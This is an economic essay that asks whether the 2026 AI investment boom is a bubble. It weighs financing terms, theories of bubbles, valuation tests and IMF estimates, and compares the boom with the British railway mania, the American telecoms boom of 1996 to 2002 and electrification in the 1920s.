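Surplus capital is most useful for explaining the terms on which companies borrowed. Investors bought nearly $300 billion of the cloud companies' bonds in ten months, and highly rated borrowers still paid less than one percentage point more than the government did. If savings were scarce, investors would very likely have demanded a larger premium to buy so much debt. But terms were getting worse for borrowers by November, and 华尔街见闻 reports that Goldman expects AI companies and projects to sell about $740 billion of bonds in 2027.

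In a note that Robertson quotes, Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights predicted that real yields would keep rising until they stopped the borrowing. Yields would have to rise very far to stop borrowing for the cloud companies' chips, because raising the required return from 10% to 11% adds only about 2.6% to the annual charge on five-year equipment. Borrowers that need new loans to finish their buildings could run into trouble much sooner if lenders refuse to lend at any interest rate.

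## Deciding whether the boom is a bubble

Economists disagree about what a bubble is. In the broadest sense, it is a price above the value of the income an asset can be expected to produce. Nobody can observe that value. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, investors require a return of 8% a year, and the payments will grow by 4% a year forever. The share is worth 5 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $125. If the payments grow by 5% instead, it is worth about $167. An investor who expects growth to be one percentage point higher will therefore value the share a third higher.

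Theories of bubbles narrow the definition by specifying why the price is too high. Each theory requires different evidence, so AI may be in a bubble under one theory but not another.

### Theories of bubbles

Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that a bubble can exist even if nobody makes a mistake. People pay more than an asset's income is worth because they expect to sell it to the next generation of savers, who will do the same. The excess price earns no income, so it has to grow as fast as the interest rate, or savers would rather lend their money. But the savings available to buy the asset grow only as fast as the economy. If the interest rate is above the economy's growth rate, the excess must eventually outgrow all the savings. Rational savers would foresee this, so the bubble would never start.

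Suppose the excess begins at a fifth of all savings. With an interest rate of 5% and growth of 3%, it would absorb all savings after 84 years. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the excess vanishes, buyers need it to grow by 16.7% a year while it lasts, and it would absorb all savings after 13 years. With an interest rate of 2%, the same 3% growth and no risk of collapse, the excess shrinks relative to savings and can last forever.

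The American economy grew by 2.2% after inflation in 2025, according to *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The ten-year real yield was 2.64% in September 2026, slightly above growth, so Tirole's condition narrowly fails. It held easily in 2021, when real yields were negative, and it could hold again if AI speeds up growth. But in his model, the bubble absorbs savings that would otherwise have paid for productive capital, so investment falls, whereas investment has risen with AI. Later economists adapted the model so that owners can borrow against overpriced assets and invest more. Even then, shares can sustain such a bubble but a chip that lasts five years cannot, because nobody will want to buy the chip at the end.

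In a theory José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong published in 2003, overconfident investors disagree because each trusts their own information too much, and they cannot easily bet against a share. Suppose everyone thinks a share's income is worth $100 on average. By next year, news will lead half of investors to value it at $120 and the other half at $80, but nobody knows who will be in which half. An owner who becomes pessimistic can sell to an optimist for $120, and an owner who becomes optimistic can keep a share they value at $120. Everybody will therefore pay $120 today, although nobody expects the income to be worth more than $100.

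This theory predicts heavy trading while prices are high, and falling prices when more shares become available or betting against them becomes easier. It fits AI developers better than the large cloud companies, because investors can easily bet against Alphabet but could hardly bet against Anthropic before its shares began trading in November 2026. Early shareholders usually cannot sell for some months after a listing. If Anthropic's share price falls when such a restriction ends, without bad news about the business, that would be evidence for Scheinkman and Xiong's theory.

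The American economist Hyman Minsky thought the danger lay in credit. In his terms, a "hedge" borrower has enough income to cover both interest and repayment. A "speculative" borrower can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one falls due. A "Ponzi" borrower has to borrow more or sell assets just to pay the interest. In good times, lenders accept more speculative and Ponzi borrowers, until a small shock leaves many of them unable to pay. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, found a similar sequence in manias over several centuries. A new opportunity raises profits, credit expands, prices rise, and borrowers fail when the credit stops.

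The AI industry has several kinds of borrower. Microsoft could repay its debts from income. CoreWeave is partly a speculative borrower because it has a loan that runs longer than its average customer contract. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its adjusted costs. That would make it a Ponzi borrower if it relied on debt, but much of its money has come from shareholders.

Haver Analytics' *Are We In An AI Bubble?* (2026) applied a Minsky-style test to all American non-financial companies. These companies spent far more than they earned as their investment surged in the late 1990s, but their income and spending were still close to balance in the third quarter of 2025. EPI also found little outside financing in the national data. In explaining how companies paid for the earlier boom, Haver Analytics emphasises debt, while EPI emphasises new shares and argues that this is why the 2001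 crash did not spread through the financial system. Both may be right, since many internet start-ups sold shares and many telecoms companies borrowed.

That reassurance is now out of date, because the large cloud companies' capital expenditure overtook their operating cash flow in 2026. National totals can also hide risky groups of companies. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 circular deals made since 2023. Companies provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. If a company that received the money runs into trouble, its backers lose expected sales and part of their investment at the same time. By Minsky's standard, parts of the AI industry look like a bubble, but Microsoft does not.

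Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained in 2009 how shares in a new technology can soar and then crash without anybody making a mistake. At first nobody knows how productive the technology will be. This uncertainty raises the share price, because fast growth would add more to the price than slow growth would take away. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, investors require a 10% annual return, and the payments will grow by either 2% or 8% a year, with equal probability. The share is worth $31.25. If growth were certain to be 5%, the average of the two rates, it would be worth $20.

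While few companies use the technology, investors can offset the risk by owning other investments. If it proves productive, the whole economy adopts it, and a disappointment would then hurt nearly every investment. Investors demand a higher return because they cannot avoid that risk. If they require 12% instead of 10%, the share falls from $31.25 to $17.50, or by 44%, even though nobody expects slower growth. The pattern looks like a foolish mania only in hindsight, because investors could not have known which technologies would succeed.

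AI may have reached that stage. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) describes an IMF scenario in which the AI boom ends in a crash that cuts global growth by up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. Investors can't easily avoid the risk from a technology that can affect the world economy this much. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares could fall sharply even as more companies find AI useful.

### Caballero's model of speculative growth

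In Caballero's model, high share prices can be self-fulfilling if people believe in them for long enough. The model depends on Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is 1.1, investors pay $110 for equipment that costs $100 to build, so companies have a reason to build more.

The investment equation is K̇/K = ψ ln q − δ, where K is the amount of capital and K̇/K is its yearly growth rate. ψ measures how strongly companies' investment responds to the valuation of capital, q, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. In Caballero's numerical example, ψ is 3 and δ is 5%. Capital stays constant when q is about 1.017, grows by 24% a year when q is 1.1, and shrinks by 20% a year when q is 0.95.

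The asset-return equation is q̇/q − δ + r_K(K)/q = R. An owner gains from a rise in q, loses from wear, and receives an income r_K on each unit of capital. Investors bid q up or down until the total equals the required return, R. At a q of 1.1 and an income of 5.8%, the yield is 5.3%, which leaves 0.3% after wear. Investors who require 1% will pay that price only if they expect q to rise by 0.7% a year.

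Without AI, each extra unit of capital earns less, because the same number of workers have to operate more machines. AI capital can do the workers' tasks, so adding it is like adding workers. In the example, income per unit of capital stays at 5.8% while companies move tasks to AI, and falls again only once AI does every task it can.

AI also moves income from workers to owners. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, but owners save a larger share as they get richer. In the example, doubling the owners' wealth raises their spending by only about 13%. The required return at which the economy can settle therefore falls as owners get richer. It is R = ρ / (1 + θW), where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience to spend, and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake.

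Capital stops changing when its income just covers the required return and depreciation, or r_K = (R + δ)q, with q at the level that keeps capital constant. This happens at three levels of capital, called steady states. The table shows the required returns implied by Caballero's parameters.

| Steady state | Capital | Use of AI | Required return | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.224 | None | 1.4% | Yes |
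| Middle | 0.383 | Partial | 0.7% | No |
| High | 0.792 | Full | −0.4% | Yes |

The negative return comes from an approximation that Caballero uses to trace the path between the steady states. The exact formula gives a return of about 0.5% at that level of wealth. The high steady state has about 3.5 times as much capital as the low one, and workers receive 46% of income in the high state, compared with 67% in the low one.

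q is the same in the low and high steady states, so shares end up no more expensive relative to the equipment behind them. Only the journey requires high prices. Investors become optimistic, q jumps, and companies build. They deploy AI, owners grow richer and save more, and the required return eventually falls enough to justify the price that investors paid at the start. This works only if companies respond to valuations neither too strongly nor too weakly.

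Interest rates can stay high for years along this path. At each moment, R = ρ + growth in owners' spending − θ × owners' spending. Early in the boom, owners expect to spend much more later, so they save now only if the return is high. Their wealth is still rising slowly, so the extra saving has little effect. Later their wealth grows faster, the saving effect dominates, and rates fall sharply. The high real yields of 2026 are consistent with the model but only weakly support it, because any investment boom would tend to raise yields.

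A loss of confidence can bring about the outcome investors fear. Suppose they lose confidence halfway along the path and q falls to 0.95. Companies stop replacing equipment, and capital starts to shrink. The owners never become rich enough to push the required return down, so the high valuations cannot last and the sellers turn out to be right. This can happen even if AI has not got any worse, so a crash would not prove that the earlier prices were a mistake.

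The high steady state can disappear if government deficits absorb savings that would have financed AI, if lenders demand wider spreads as AI companies borrow more, or if faster obsolescence means that capital has to earn more each year. In the example, AI capital earns 5.8% once companies have put AI to full use, and it needs to earn 5.0%. Raising the required return or yearly depreciation by about 0.8 percentage points would remove the high steady state. So would AI that proved less productive than expected. If AI is productive enough, the low steady state disappears instead, and the boom no longer depends on confidence.

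Real ten-year yields rose by 0.6 points between May and September 2026, but this rise should not be compared too literally with the 0.8 in the example. The example assumes wear of 5% a year, which suits a building, and AI chips wear out several times faster.

The income shift central to the model has also not shown up yet. EPI found that profits' share of income at companies outside finance rose by about five percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, but workers had regained two of those points by the end of 2025. EPI attributes this recovery mostly to the end of the pandemic, whose shortages had let companies raise prices. AI may not yet do enough work to affect the national figures. Caballero calls the model a "possibility argument" and does not claim that today's prices fully fit it.

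### Testing share prices

The price-to-earnings ratio is what investors pay for a dollar of yearly profit. EPI puts it at about 40 for the American stock market in early 2026, higher than in 1929 and below only the peak around 2000. A fall to 30, slightly above the average for 1989 to 2019, would cost American households about $10 trillion of their $40 trillion in shares if profits stayed the same.

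A ratio of 40 matches the version that the economist Robert Shiller popularised, which divides share prices by average profit over ten years. Averaging smooths out the effect of recessions, but it makes shares look expensive after profits have grown quickly. If profits have risen by 10% a year for a decade, a market priced at 27 times this year's profit has a ratio of 40.

Ratios based on current profit have the opposite fault, because an investment boom raises profits temporarily. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips. The chip maker records a profit of $70 billion at once, while the buyer records a cost of $20 billion a year for five years. Their combined profit rises by $50 billion in the first year. If the buyer then stops ordering, the chip maker's profit disappears but the buyer's yearly cost remains. Shares can therefore look reasonably priced at the peak of a boom.

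Statisticians have tried to detect bubbles from the path of prices alone. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the best-known method, which tests whether a price, or its ratio to income, moves away from its past level at an accelerating rate. The simplest model is x(t) = ρ × x(t − 1) plus random news, where ρ is unrelated to Caballero's ρ. The series wanders without direction if ρ is 1, but its growth compounds if ρ is above 1. With a monthly ρ of 1.02, a 10% gap between price and value doubles in about three years. The method repeats the test over many overlapping periods because a single test covering both a boom and the following crash could miss the boom.

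A test for explosive price growth is of limited use for AI because income has also grown explosively, above all at Anthropic, and could explain the steep rise in prices. A test on price-to-earnings ratios would be fairer but less likely to find a bubble, since ratios have risen less than prices. In Pástor and Veronesi's theory, good news about a technology of unknown value can also make prices rise steeply.

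Concentration is easier to measure. Caballero notes that the largest technology companies recently made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The IMF considered this kind of concentration riskier than in the dot-com years, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). Investors can use concentration to judge how much damage a fall in a few shares would do, but it is poor evidence that those shares are overpriced. A company that earns 8% of all profits should make up roughly 8% of the market. EPI also found that technology shares had outperformed the rest of the market by less than they did before 2000.

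Share sales may reveal whether managers think their shares are overpriced, since that would give them a reason to sell new ones. The economists Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler found in 2000 that American shares tended to do badly after years when companies relied heavily on selling new ones for finance. Alphabet got about 30% of the money it raised in the third quarter of 2026 from shares. But the large cloud companies as a group have raised far more from bonds than from shares, and they were still paying dividends and buying back shares.

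AI developers have relied much more on shareholders, but they had few alternatives while they were losing money. New listings also do not resemble those of the dot-com years. In 1999, nearly 480 American companies went public, and their shares rose by about 70% on average on the first day. 凤凰网 reports that two Australian data-centre companies suspended their plans to list in October 2026 because markets were too volatile. Investors would probably have bought their shares in a mania.

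### Updating the IMF's estimate

In January 2026, the IMF estimated that the broad American stock market was overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com years, mainly because strong profit growth had kept price-to-earnings ratios from rising as much. It also warned that American shares were worth 226% of yearly output, compared with 132% in 2001.

Overvaluation half as large as in the dot-com era is much less reassuring when the market is larger relative to the economy. The IMF did not say how large the earlier overvaluation was, but if prices were 40% too high then and 20% too high in January, the excess would have equalled about 38% of a year's output in both cases, based on the IMF's market values. A smaller percentage fall could therefore destroy as much wealth, relative to the economy, as the dot-com crash did.

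The IMF's October reports put more weight on the danger, and now count a fall in AI-related assets among the three main risks to financial stability. 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) lists high AI valuations and rising debt among the reasons. But profits at the core AI companies have eased the pressure on valuations so far, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). Vamvakidis and Wu give no new figure for overvaluation.

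As a rough calculation, suppose that in January investors required a return of 7% a year after inflation and expected profits to grow by 4%. If the required return rises by 0.6 points, in line with real yields, shares are worth 17% less, and profits would have to be about 20% higher to offset this. Alphabet's operating profit grew by more than that in the year to the third quarter, but Meta's fell. American share prices had fallen by nearly 10% by November, which removed some of any overvaluation. Some of these changes increase overvaluation and others reduce it, so the January figure is no longer a safe guide, although there is no evidence in the record that overvaluation has reached the level of 2000.

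### Overpriced, overbuilt or disappointing

People who call AI a bubble may mean that shares in AI companies are overpriced, that companies are building too many data centres, or that the technology will do less than people hoped. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The table compares three possible outcomes for the earlier example of a $100 billion data centre, which must earn $20.5 billion a year after running costs to give its investors a 10% return. An investor who requires that return will value the data centre in proportion to what it earns.

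| Outcome | Yearly earnings after running costs ($bn) | What the data centre is worth ($bn) | What investors paid for it ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shares were overpriced | 25 | 122 | 195 |
| Only the building was excessive | 15 | 73 | 73 |
| Only the technology disappointed | 21 | 102 | 102 |

In the first row, investors expected earnings of $40 billion and lost more than a third of their money. The company was still right to build the data centre, because it is worth more than it cost.

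In the second row, AI works as well as anyone hoped, but rival companies have built so many data centres that the price of computing falls. Investors foresaw this and paid only $73 billion for shares in a project that cost $100 billion. The company built anyway because it feared losing its customers to rivals. Those customers benefit greatly from cheap computing.

In the last row, developers promised AI that could replace whole departments, but customers got a good assistant. Builders and investors never believed the promise. They built and paid for the assistant, and they earn slightly more than they required.

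EPI points out that AI could greatly raise productivity and still fail to produce profits. Haver Analytics describes a similar case, fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, which lost investors enormous sums but went on to support the internet economy.

The IMF's worst scenario, as 凤凰网 describes it, begins if AI falls short of expectations or if AI companies earn far less than expected. It makes sense to treat these together when assessing financial stability, because share prices would fall in both cases, but they are very different for a forecast of AI progress. If profits are low because computing has become cheap, researchers can buy more of it, but cheap computing will help them much less if the technology itself falls short.

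The evidence is strongest for the claim about share prices. Valuations are high by historical standards, required returns have risen, and Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October 2026 that expectations were too high for the near term.

There is little sign of overbuilding so far, since Amazon and Anthropic are both still short of computing capacity. The risk lies in what companies plan to build next, because current demand is weak evidence that those data centres will be filled too. According to 凤凰网, Van Nieuwerburgh now expects American spending on data centres and related infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. In March 2026 he estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP.

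The claim that the technology will disappoint has the least support, because Anthropic's existing customers now spend much more on its models. AI could still fall short of the much larger gains that the spending plans for 2030 require.

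## Comparing AI with railways, electrification and telecoms

Earlier technology booms show how long construction can continue after share prices fall, how far investment can drop and what the builders leave behind. But a forecaster can support almost any prediction by choosing which boom to cite. Britain, for example, had two large railway manias within about ten years. The 1840s mania ruined many of its investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the 1830s mania as giant and wildly speculative, yet profitable for its investors.

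Opinions of the 1830s railway boom also changed over time. Parliament authorised 956 miles of new line in 1836, up from 201 the year before (FRED, *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*, 2012), and a crash followed in 1837. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) recounts that the lines cost about £75 million instead of the planned £50 million. It also reports that at the end of 1841 a railway newspaper said almost any other use of the money would have paid better. Two years later, dividends had risen and investors wanted more railways.

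A fair comparison should therefore cover the same points for every boom: where the capital came from, what returns the technology had already shown, what ended the boom, how far investment fall, and what happened to the technology afterwards. It should also select booms by how much they built rather than by how they ended, because people mostly remember a boom as a mania if it crashed. Three or four cases are too few to give a probability that AI investment will crash, but they can show how a crash works and how large it might be.

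### The railway mania of the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and many observers thought the network was nearly complete. Then good harvests ended a long depression, interest rates fell and the existing lines became busier. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose by 41% between 1843 and 1846, while their mileage grew by only 25%. Railways were already paying dividends at the start of 1843, averaging 4.4% of the money shareholders had paid in, and a few lines paid 10%.

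A railway company needed an act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell. The mileage Parliament authorised each year therefore records what companies planned, and the money invested shows what they went on to build. The table takes authorised mileage from FRED and all other figures from Odlyzko.

| Year | Miles authorised | Invested (£m) | Investment as share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
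|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 90 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 810 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,816 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,540 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,295 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 373 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 16 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 7 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |
| 1852 | 231 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 2,045 |

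Promoters usually said a railway line would cost about £20,000 a mile, so the plans Parliament approved from 1844 to 1846 implied spending of roughly £160 million. Many more schemes never won approval. In November 1845 *The Times* published a list of 1,263 new projects that together needed £563 million, slightly more than the country produced in a year.

An index of all British railway shares almost doubled between the start of 1843 and its peak on 8 August 1845, according to *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). It had fallen 18% by the end of November, as potato blight spread, the Bank of England raised its interest rate and investors saw how many rival lines were planned. By April 1850 it was 66% below its peak. Yet railway investment more than tripled between 1845 and 1847.

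Construction continued largely because of how companies sold their shares. A subscriber paid a deposit of about a tenth of a share's full price and promised the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed cash. If the deposit on a £20 share was £2, and investors came to think the fully paid share was worth £22, the subscriber could sell the £2 stake for £4. *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) found that new railway shares beat the market by an average of 107% on their first day of trading in 1845. If subscribers had paid in full, the gain would have been about 7%.

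Investors could buy railway shares in 1845 for a small deposit, but they had to pay the rest later. At the end of that year, 186 newly listed railway companies had collected £15.6 million of the £158 million their shareholders owed. Companies called in the rest mostly between 1846 and 1848. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that a company's shares did 9.7 percentage points worse than other railway shares in the week of a call. The shares recovered about half of that loss within five weeks, which suggests many owners were selling to raise cash rather than because they had learned something new about the railway.

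A financial crisis in the autumn of 1847 brought down banks and merchants, and a parliamentary committee named railway spending as one of its causes. In October 1848 several leading railways announced they would postpone much of their planned construction. By 1851 railway investment had fallen to £9.9 million, 77% below its peak. Britain opened about 5,300 miles of line between 1843 and 1852, a little over half of what Parliament had authorised during the boom.

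The new lines earned far less than the old ones. At the York and North Midland Railway, routes that Parliament had authorised before the mania returned 7% a year, those authorised in 1845 returned 0.6%, and those authorised in 1846 returned less than 0.1%. Charlotte Brontë, who owned shares in the company, wrote in 1849 that they had cost £50, risen to £120 and fallen to £20.

Odlyzko attributes the losses to a combination of ordinary errors. Official projections were for an annual profit of about 7% of capital. A line expected to cost £100,000, with running costs at 40% of revenue, needed revenue of about £11,700 a year to achieve this. But construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs were half of revenue. Such a line would cost £150,000, collect about £7,600 a year and make a profit of £3,800, or 2.5% of capital. By the end of 1850, the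 established railways' dividends averaged 2.9%.

Railway customers did much better than investors. Railway revenue more than doubled, from £12.7 million in 1850 to £26.4 million in 1860, and the network passed 10,000 miles. But revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856, and Campbell found that dividends barely recovered to their earlier level over the next two decades.

### Whether railway investors were deluded

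Odlyzko calls the railway mania a collective hallucination because investors had enough information to see that their plans could not work. By mid-1846, people on both sides of the debate expected a network of at least 20,000 miles within a few years, at a cost of about £400 million. Investors hoped for a return of 10%, or £40 million a year. Even if running costs took only 40% of revenue, the railways would have needed revenue of about £67 million a year, roughly an eighth of GDP, compared with £6.1 million in 1845.

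Very few people did this calculation. Critics argued instead about whether the country could afford to build so much so fast. When the science writer Dionysius Lardner showed in October 1846 that the industry as a whole would earn meagre profits, investors ignored him.

They also relied on the wrong measure of success. Supporters said that traffic on the first railways had exceeded all expectations, and passenger numbers on 13 well-established lines in 1846 were indeed 2.3 times what the promoters had forecast. But revenue on the early railways was only about as high as forecast, because many of the extra passengers made short, cheap trips between local stations. Judging AI companies by how much text their models process risks the same mistake, since a company can serve far more text without earning proportionately more money.

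Campbell agrees that investors misjudged the long run but argues that they behaved rationally given what they expected. He compared railway shares with those of the 22 largest companies in other industries in each of 417 weeks. If investors had irrationally favoured railways, railway shares should have been more expensive than other shares with similar risk and growth. Railway shares initially appeared overpriced in 80 weeks. That number fell to zero when Campbell accounted for each company's dividend growth over the next two years, but was 41 when he accounted for six years of growth.

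Railway investors correctly foresaw that dividends would rise until 1847 but not that they would collapse afterwards. The overall figures fit this reading, since shares in the established railways rose by 72% up to August 1845 and their dividends rose by 66% up to July 1847.

Campbell and Odlyzko disagree less than they seem to, because they are mainly explaining different things. Campbell's test covers the shares of railways already running. Odlyzko's argument is about the new lines, and he accepts that the case against them was not conclusive in mid-1845. Even the new lines' shares were not obviously too expensive. Campbell calculates that investors valued these shares at no more than 18% above their full cost. A dividend of 5.3% on that cost would have matched the yield on other shares, and prospectuses promised 7.9% on average.

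This makes the mania more a case of overbuilding than of absurd share prices. Paying £118 for a railway that costs £100 is a modest mistake compared with building one that will earn less than 1% a year. Campbell explains persuasively why shares rose in 1845, but his evidence does little to justify the roughly £75 million that investors put into construction in 1847 and 1848, after Lardner had published his warning.

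The identity of the investors is also evidence that the railway boom was not simply the work of naive investors. In the subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, Campbell and Turner found that merchants had pledged 30.7% of the capital, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, had pledged 1.2%. However, the 1846 list omits anyone who subscribed less than £2,000. Subscribers could also sell their shares to people on neither list, so the lists don't show who owned the shares when the railway companies called for further payments.

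Pástor and Veronesi's theory holds that share prices fall once a new technology becomes a risk to the whole economy. In *'The Greatest Bubble in History': Stock Prices during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2010) tested the theory on daily share prices and found little support for it.

### Whether low government yields started it

Savers who wanted a safe income in the 1840s bought consols, government bonds that paid £3 a year forever on each £100 of face value. In April 1844 their price reached £100. In the standard account, given in the popular history Railway Wonders of the World, consols had become so expensive that people turned to railways for a better return.

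In 1844 a House of Commons committee expected the railways to expand greatly, partly because of a "redundance of Capital in the Country" and partly because investors had lost so much on foreign ventures that they were unwilling to try them again. This is close to the modern idea of surplus capital. The timing also fits that idea better than it does for AI, because yields on government debt fell just before the railway boom but rose during the AI boom.

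But yields on consols fell only slightly, from about 3.4% at the start of the decade to 3% in 1844. If investors wanted two percentage points more from a railway share than from consols, their required return fell from 5.4% to 5%. That would raise the value of a share with a steady dividend by 8%, but the established railways' shares rose by 72%.

If surplus savings had driven up railway shares, they should have raised other share prices too, but Campbell's index of non-railway companies rose by only 16% over the same period. A general search for better returns therefore explains at most a minor part of the rise in railway shares, and expectations about railways explain the rest. Cheap money probably mattered more for the first new schemes of 1843 and 1844 than for the spending of 1847, when money was scarce and shareholders were meeting commitments they had already made.

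### The American telecoms boom

In 1996 Congress opened local telephone markets to competition, and dozens of new companies began to build networks. Established telephone companies earned good profits, but the new networks had earned almost no returns. The new companies raised money from shareholders, banks and buyers of high-risk bonds based on a forecast that internet traffic would grow extraordinarily fast.

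The best-known version of that forecast came from WorldCom, a telephone company whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. Its executives said for years that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. Traffic had grown at about that rate briefly in 1995 and 1996. But by 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, had estimated that it was doubling only about once a year.

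Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and 157-fold in two years, while traffic that doubles once a year grows only fourfold in two years. If a company built for the faster rate and traffic grew at the slower one, it would be using about 2.5% of its network after two years, even though its customers had quadrupled their use. Demand for the internet grew faster than demand for almost anything else, but the companies building the networks had planned for much faster growth.

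Telecoms equipment makers lent their customers money to buy equipment, an arrangement that has returned in the AI boom. By 2000 Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had committed about $8 billion to such loans and guarantees. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which provided wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more, and Lucent lost the customer and the money it had lent at the same time. Lucent's annual revenue fell by about two thirds between 1999 and 2002, partly because it had split off some businesses.

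Some network owners also sold capacity to each other, including Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables around the world. If two companies swapped the use of similar cables, each could report a sale, though neither had gained an outside customer. WorldCom recorded ordinary running costs as investment, which inflated its profits by billions of dollars.

Odlyzko puts the cost of the new American long-distance fibre networks at around $100 billion. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost of laying cable is digging the trench, and adding extra fibres at the same time is cheap. But better equipment also let each fibre carry much more traffic, so capacity grew even where nobody laid new cable. Prices collapsed on busy routes, and network companies that had borrowed heavily could not pay their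 interest.

Technology shares peaked in March 2000. Internet start-ups, which were among the networks' customers, ran out of money, and lenders then stopped refinancing the networks. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Capital spending by American telecoms and cable companies fell from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003, according to the industry association USTelecom.

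Internet use kept growing every year. About half of American adults were online in 2000 and about two thirds in 2005. New owners bought the networks for a fraction of what they had cost. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for just over 60% of Global Crossing, and could then sell capacity cheaply and still make money. The low prices helped video and other services that needed a lot of capacity, but not the investors who had paid for the cables.

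### Electrification in the 1920s

American electricity companies had a stronger record than the new telecoms networks or the railways of 1845. Their customers paid steadily, and the share of homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to about two thirds in 1930. Factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors, which let them rearrange their machines and produce more.

The weakness was in how the companies were owned. Financiers such as Samuel Insull of Chicago built pyramids of holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Suppose a power company has $100 million of assets, half of them funded by debt. A holding company can buy its $50 million of shares by borrowing $25 million, and a second holding company can buy the first one's $25 million of shares by borrowing $12.5 million. The top investors then control $100 million of assets with $12.5 million,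 and a 12.5% fall in the assets' value wipes out their investment.

Samuel Insull's main utility holding company failed in 1932, after the stock market crash of 1929 and the onset of the Depression, but most of the power stations it controlled kept running. Electricity output fell by only about 14% between 1929 and 1932 and passed its old peak by 1935. Private utilities, however, cut their construction spending by more than four fifths between 1930 and 1933. The Depression makes it hard to say how much of that cut the earlier boom caused.

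| Question | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, 1996–2002 | American electricity, 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of capital | Individuals who bought partly paid shares | Bonds, new shares, bank and supplier loans | Bonds and shares, with debt at several levels |
| Returns already shown | Dividends of 4% to 7%, and 10% on a few lines | Good at old telephone companies, almost none at new networks | Steady profits from paying customers |
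| What ended the boom | Calls, the crisis of 1847 and poor returns on new lines | Revenue too low to pay interest, then no new loans | The 1929 crash and the Depression |
| Fall in investment | 77% in four years | About half in three years | More than four fifths in three years |
| Use of the technology afterwards | Revenue doubled in ten years | Traffic kept growing fast | A small fall, then a new peak by 1935 |

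Each of these cases involved a crash despite strong earlier returns. Investment fell by half to about four fifths within four years, while use of the technology kept growing or soon recovered. The crashes usually had financial causes, and the technology worked as well afterwards as before.

### Why the published investment shares disagree

People often measure a boom by its investment as a share of GDP. The published figures seem to conflict because some are averages over many years and others are for a single peak year. In the table, the averages come from Van Nieuwerburgh, except the one for British railways, which uses Odlyzko's figures for investment and GDP. The telecoms peak comes from Wachter and Wachter.

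| Boom | Period averaged | Yearly average | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1835–1860 | 2.1% | 7.3% (1847) |
| American railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | |
| American electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | |
| American interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | |
| American telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| AI | 2025–2032 | 2.8% (projected) | 2.5% (2026, so far) |

Comparisons between AI and the British railways depend heavily on the years chosen. Railway investment was 7.3% of GDP in 1847, but averaged 3.8% from 1844 to 1851 and 2.1% from 1835 to 1860. As a share of GDP, railway investment at its peak was about three times as large as AI investment at its peak, but AI looks like the bigger boom if its peak year is compared with the railways' 26-year average. Railways also accounted for half of all British investment in 1847, while AI accounts for about a seventh of American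 private investment in 2026.

Even the peak figures vary between sources. Campbell cites the economic historian Brian Mitchell, who put railway investment at 5.7% of GDP in 1846, 6.7% in 1847 and 4.7% in 1848. Odlyzko's figures are lower for 1846 and higher for 1847 and 1848, but over the three years together the two sets of estimates differ by less than half a percentage point. Telecoms companies' own capital expenditure was about 1.2% of GDP in 2000, so the 1.5% peak presumably includes equipment that other businesses bought.

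The AI figure for 2026 compares the large cloud companies' worldwide capital expenditure with American GDP. Excluding the pre-boom baseline, it is about 2%. With or without that baseline, AI spending is already larger relative to GDP than spending in the telecoms boom was.

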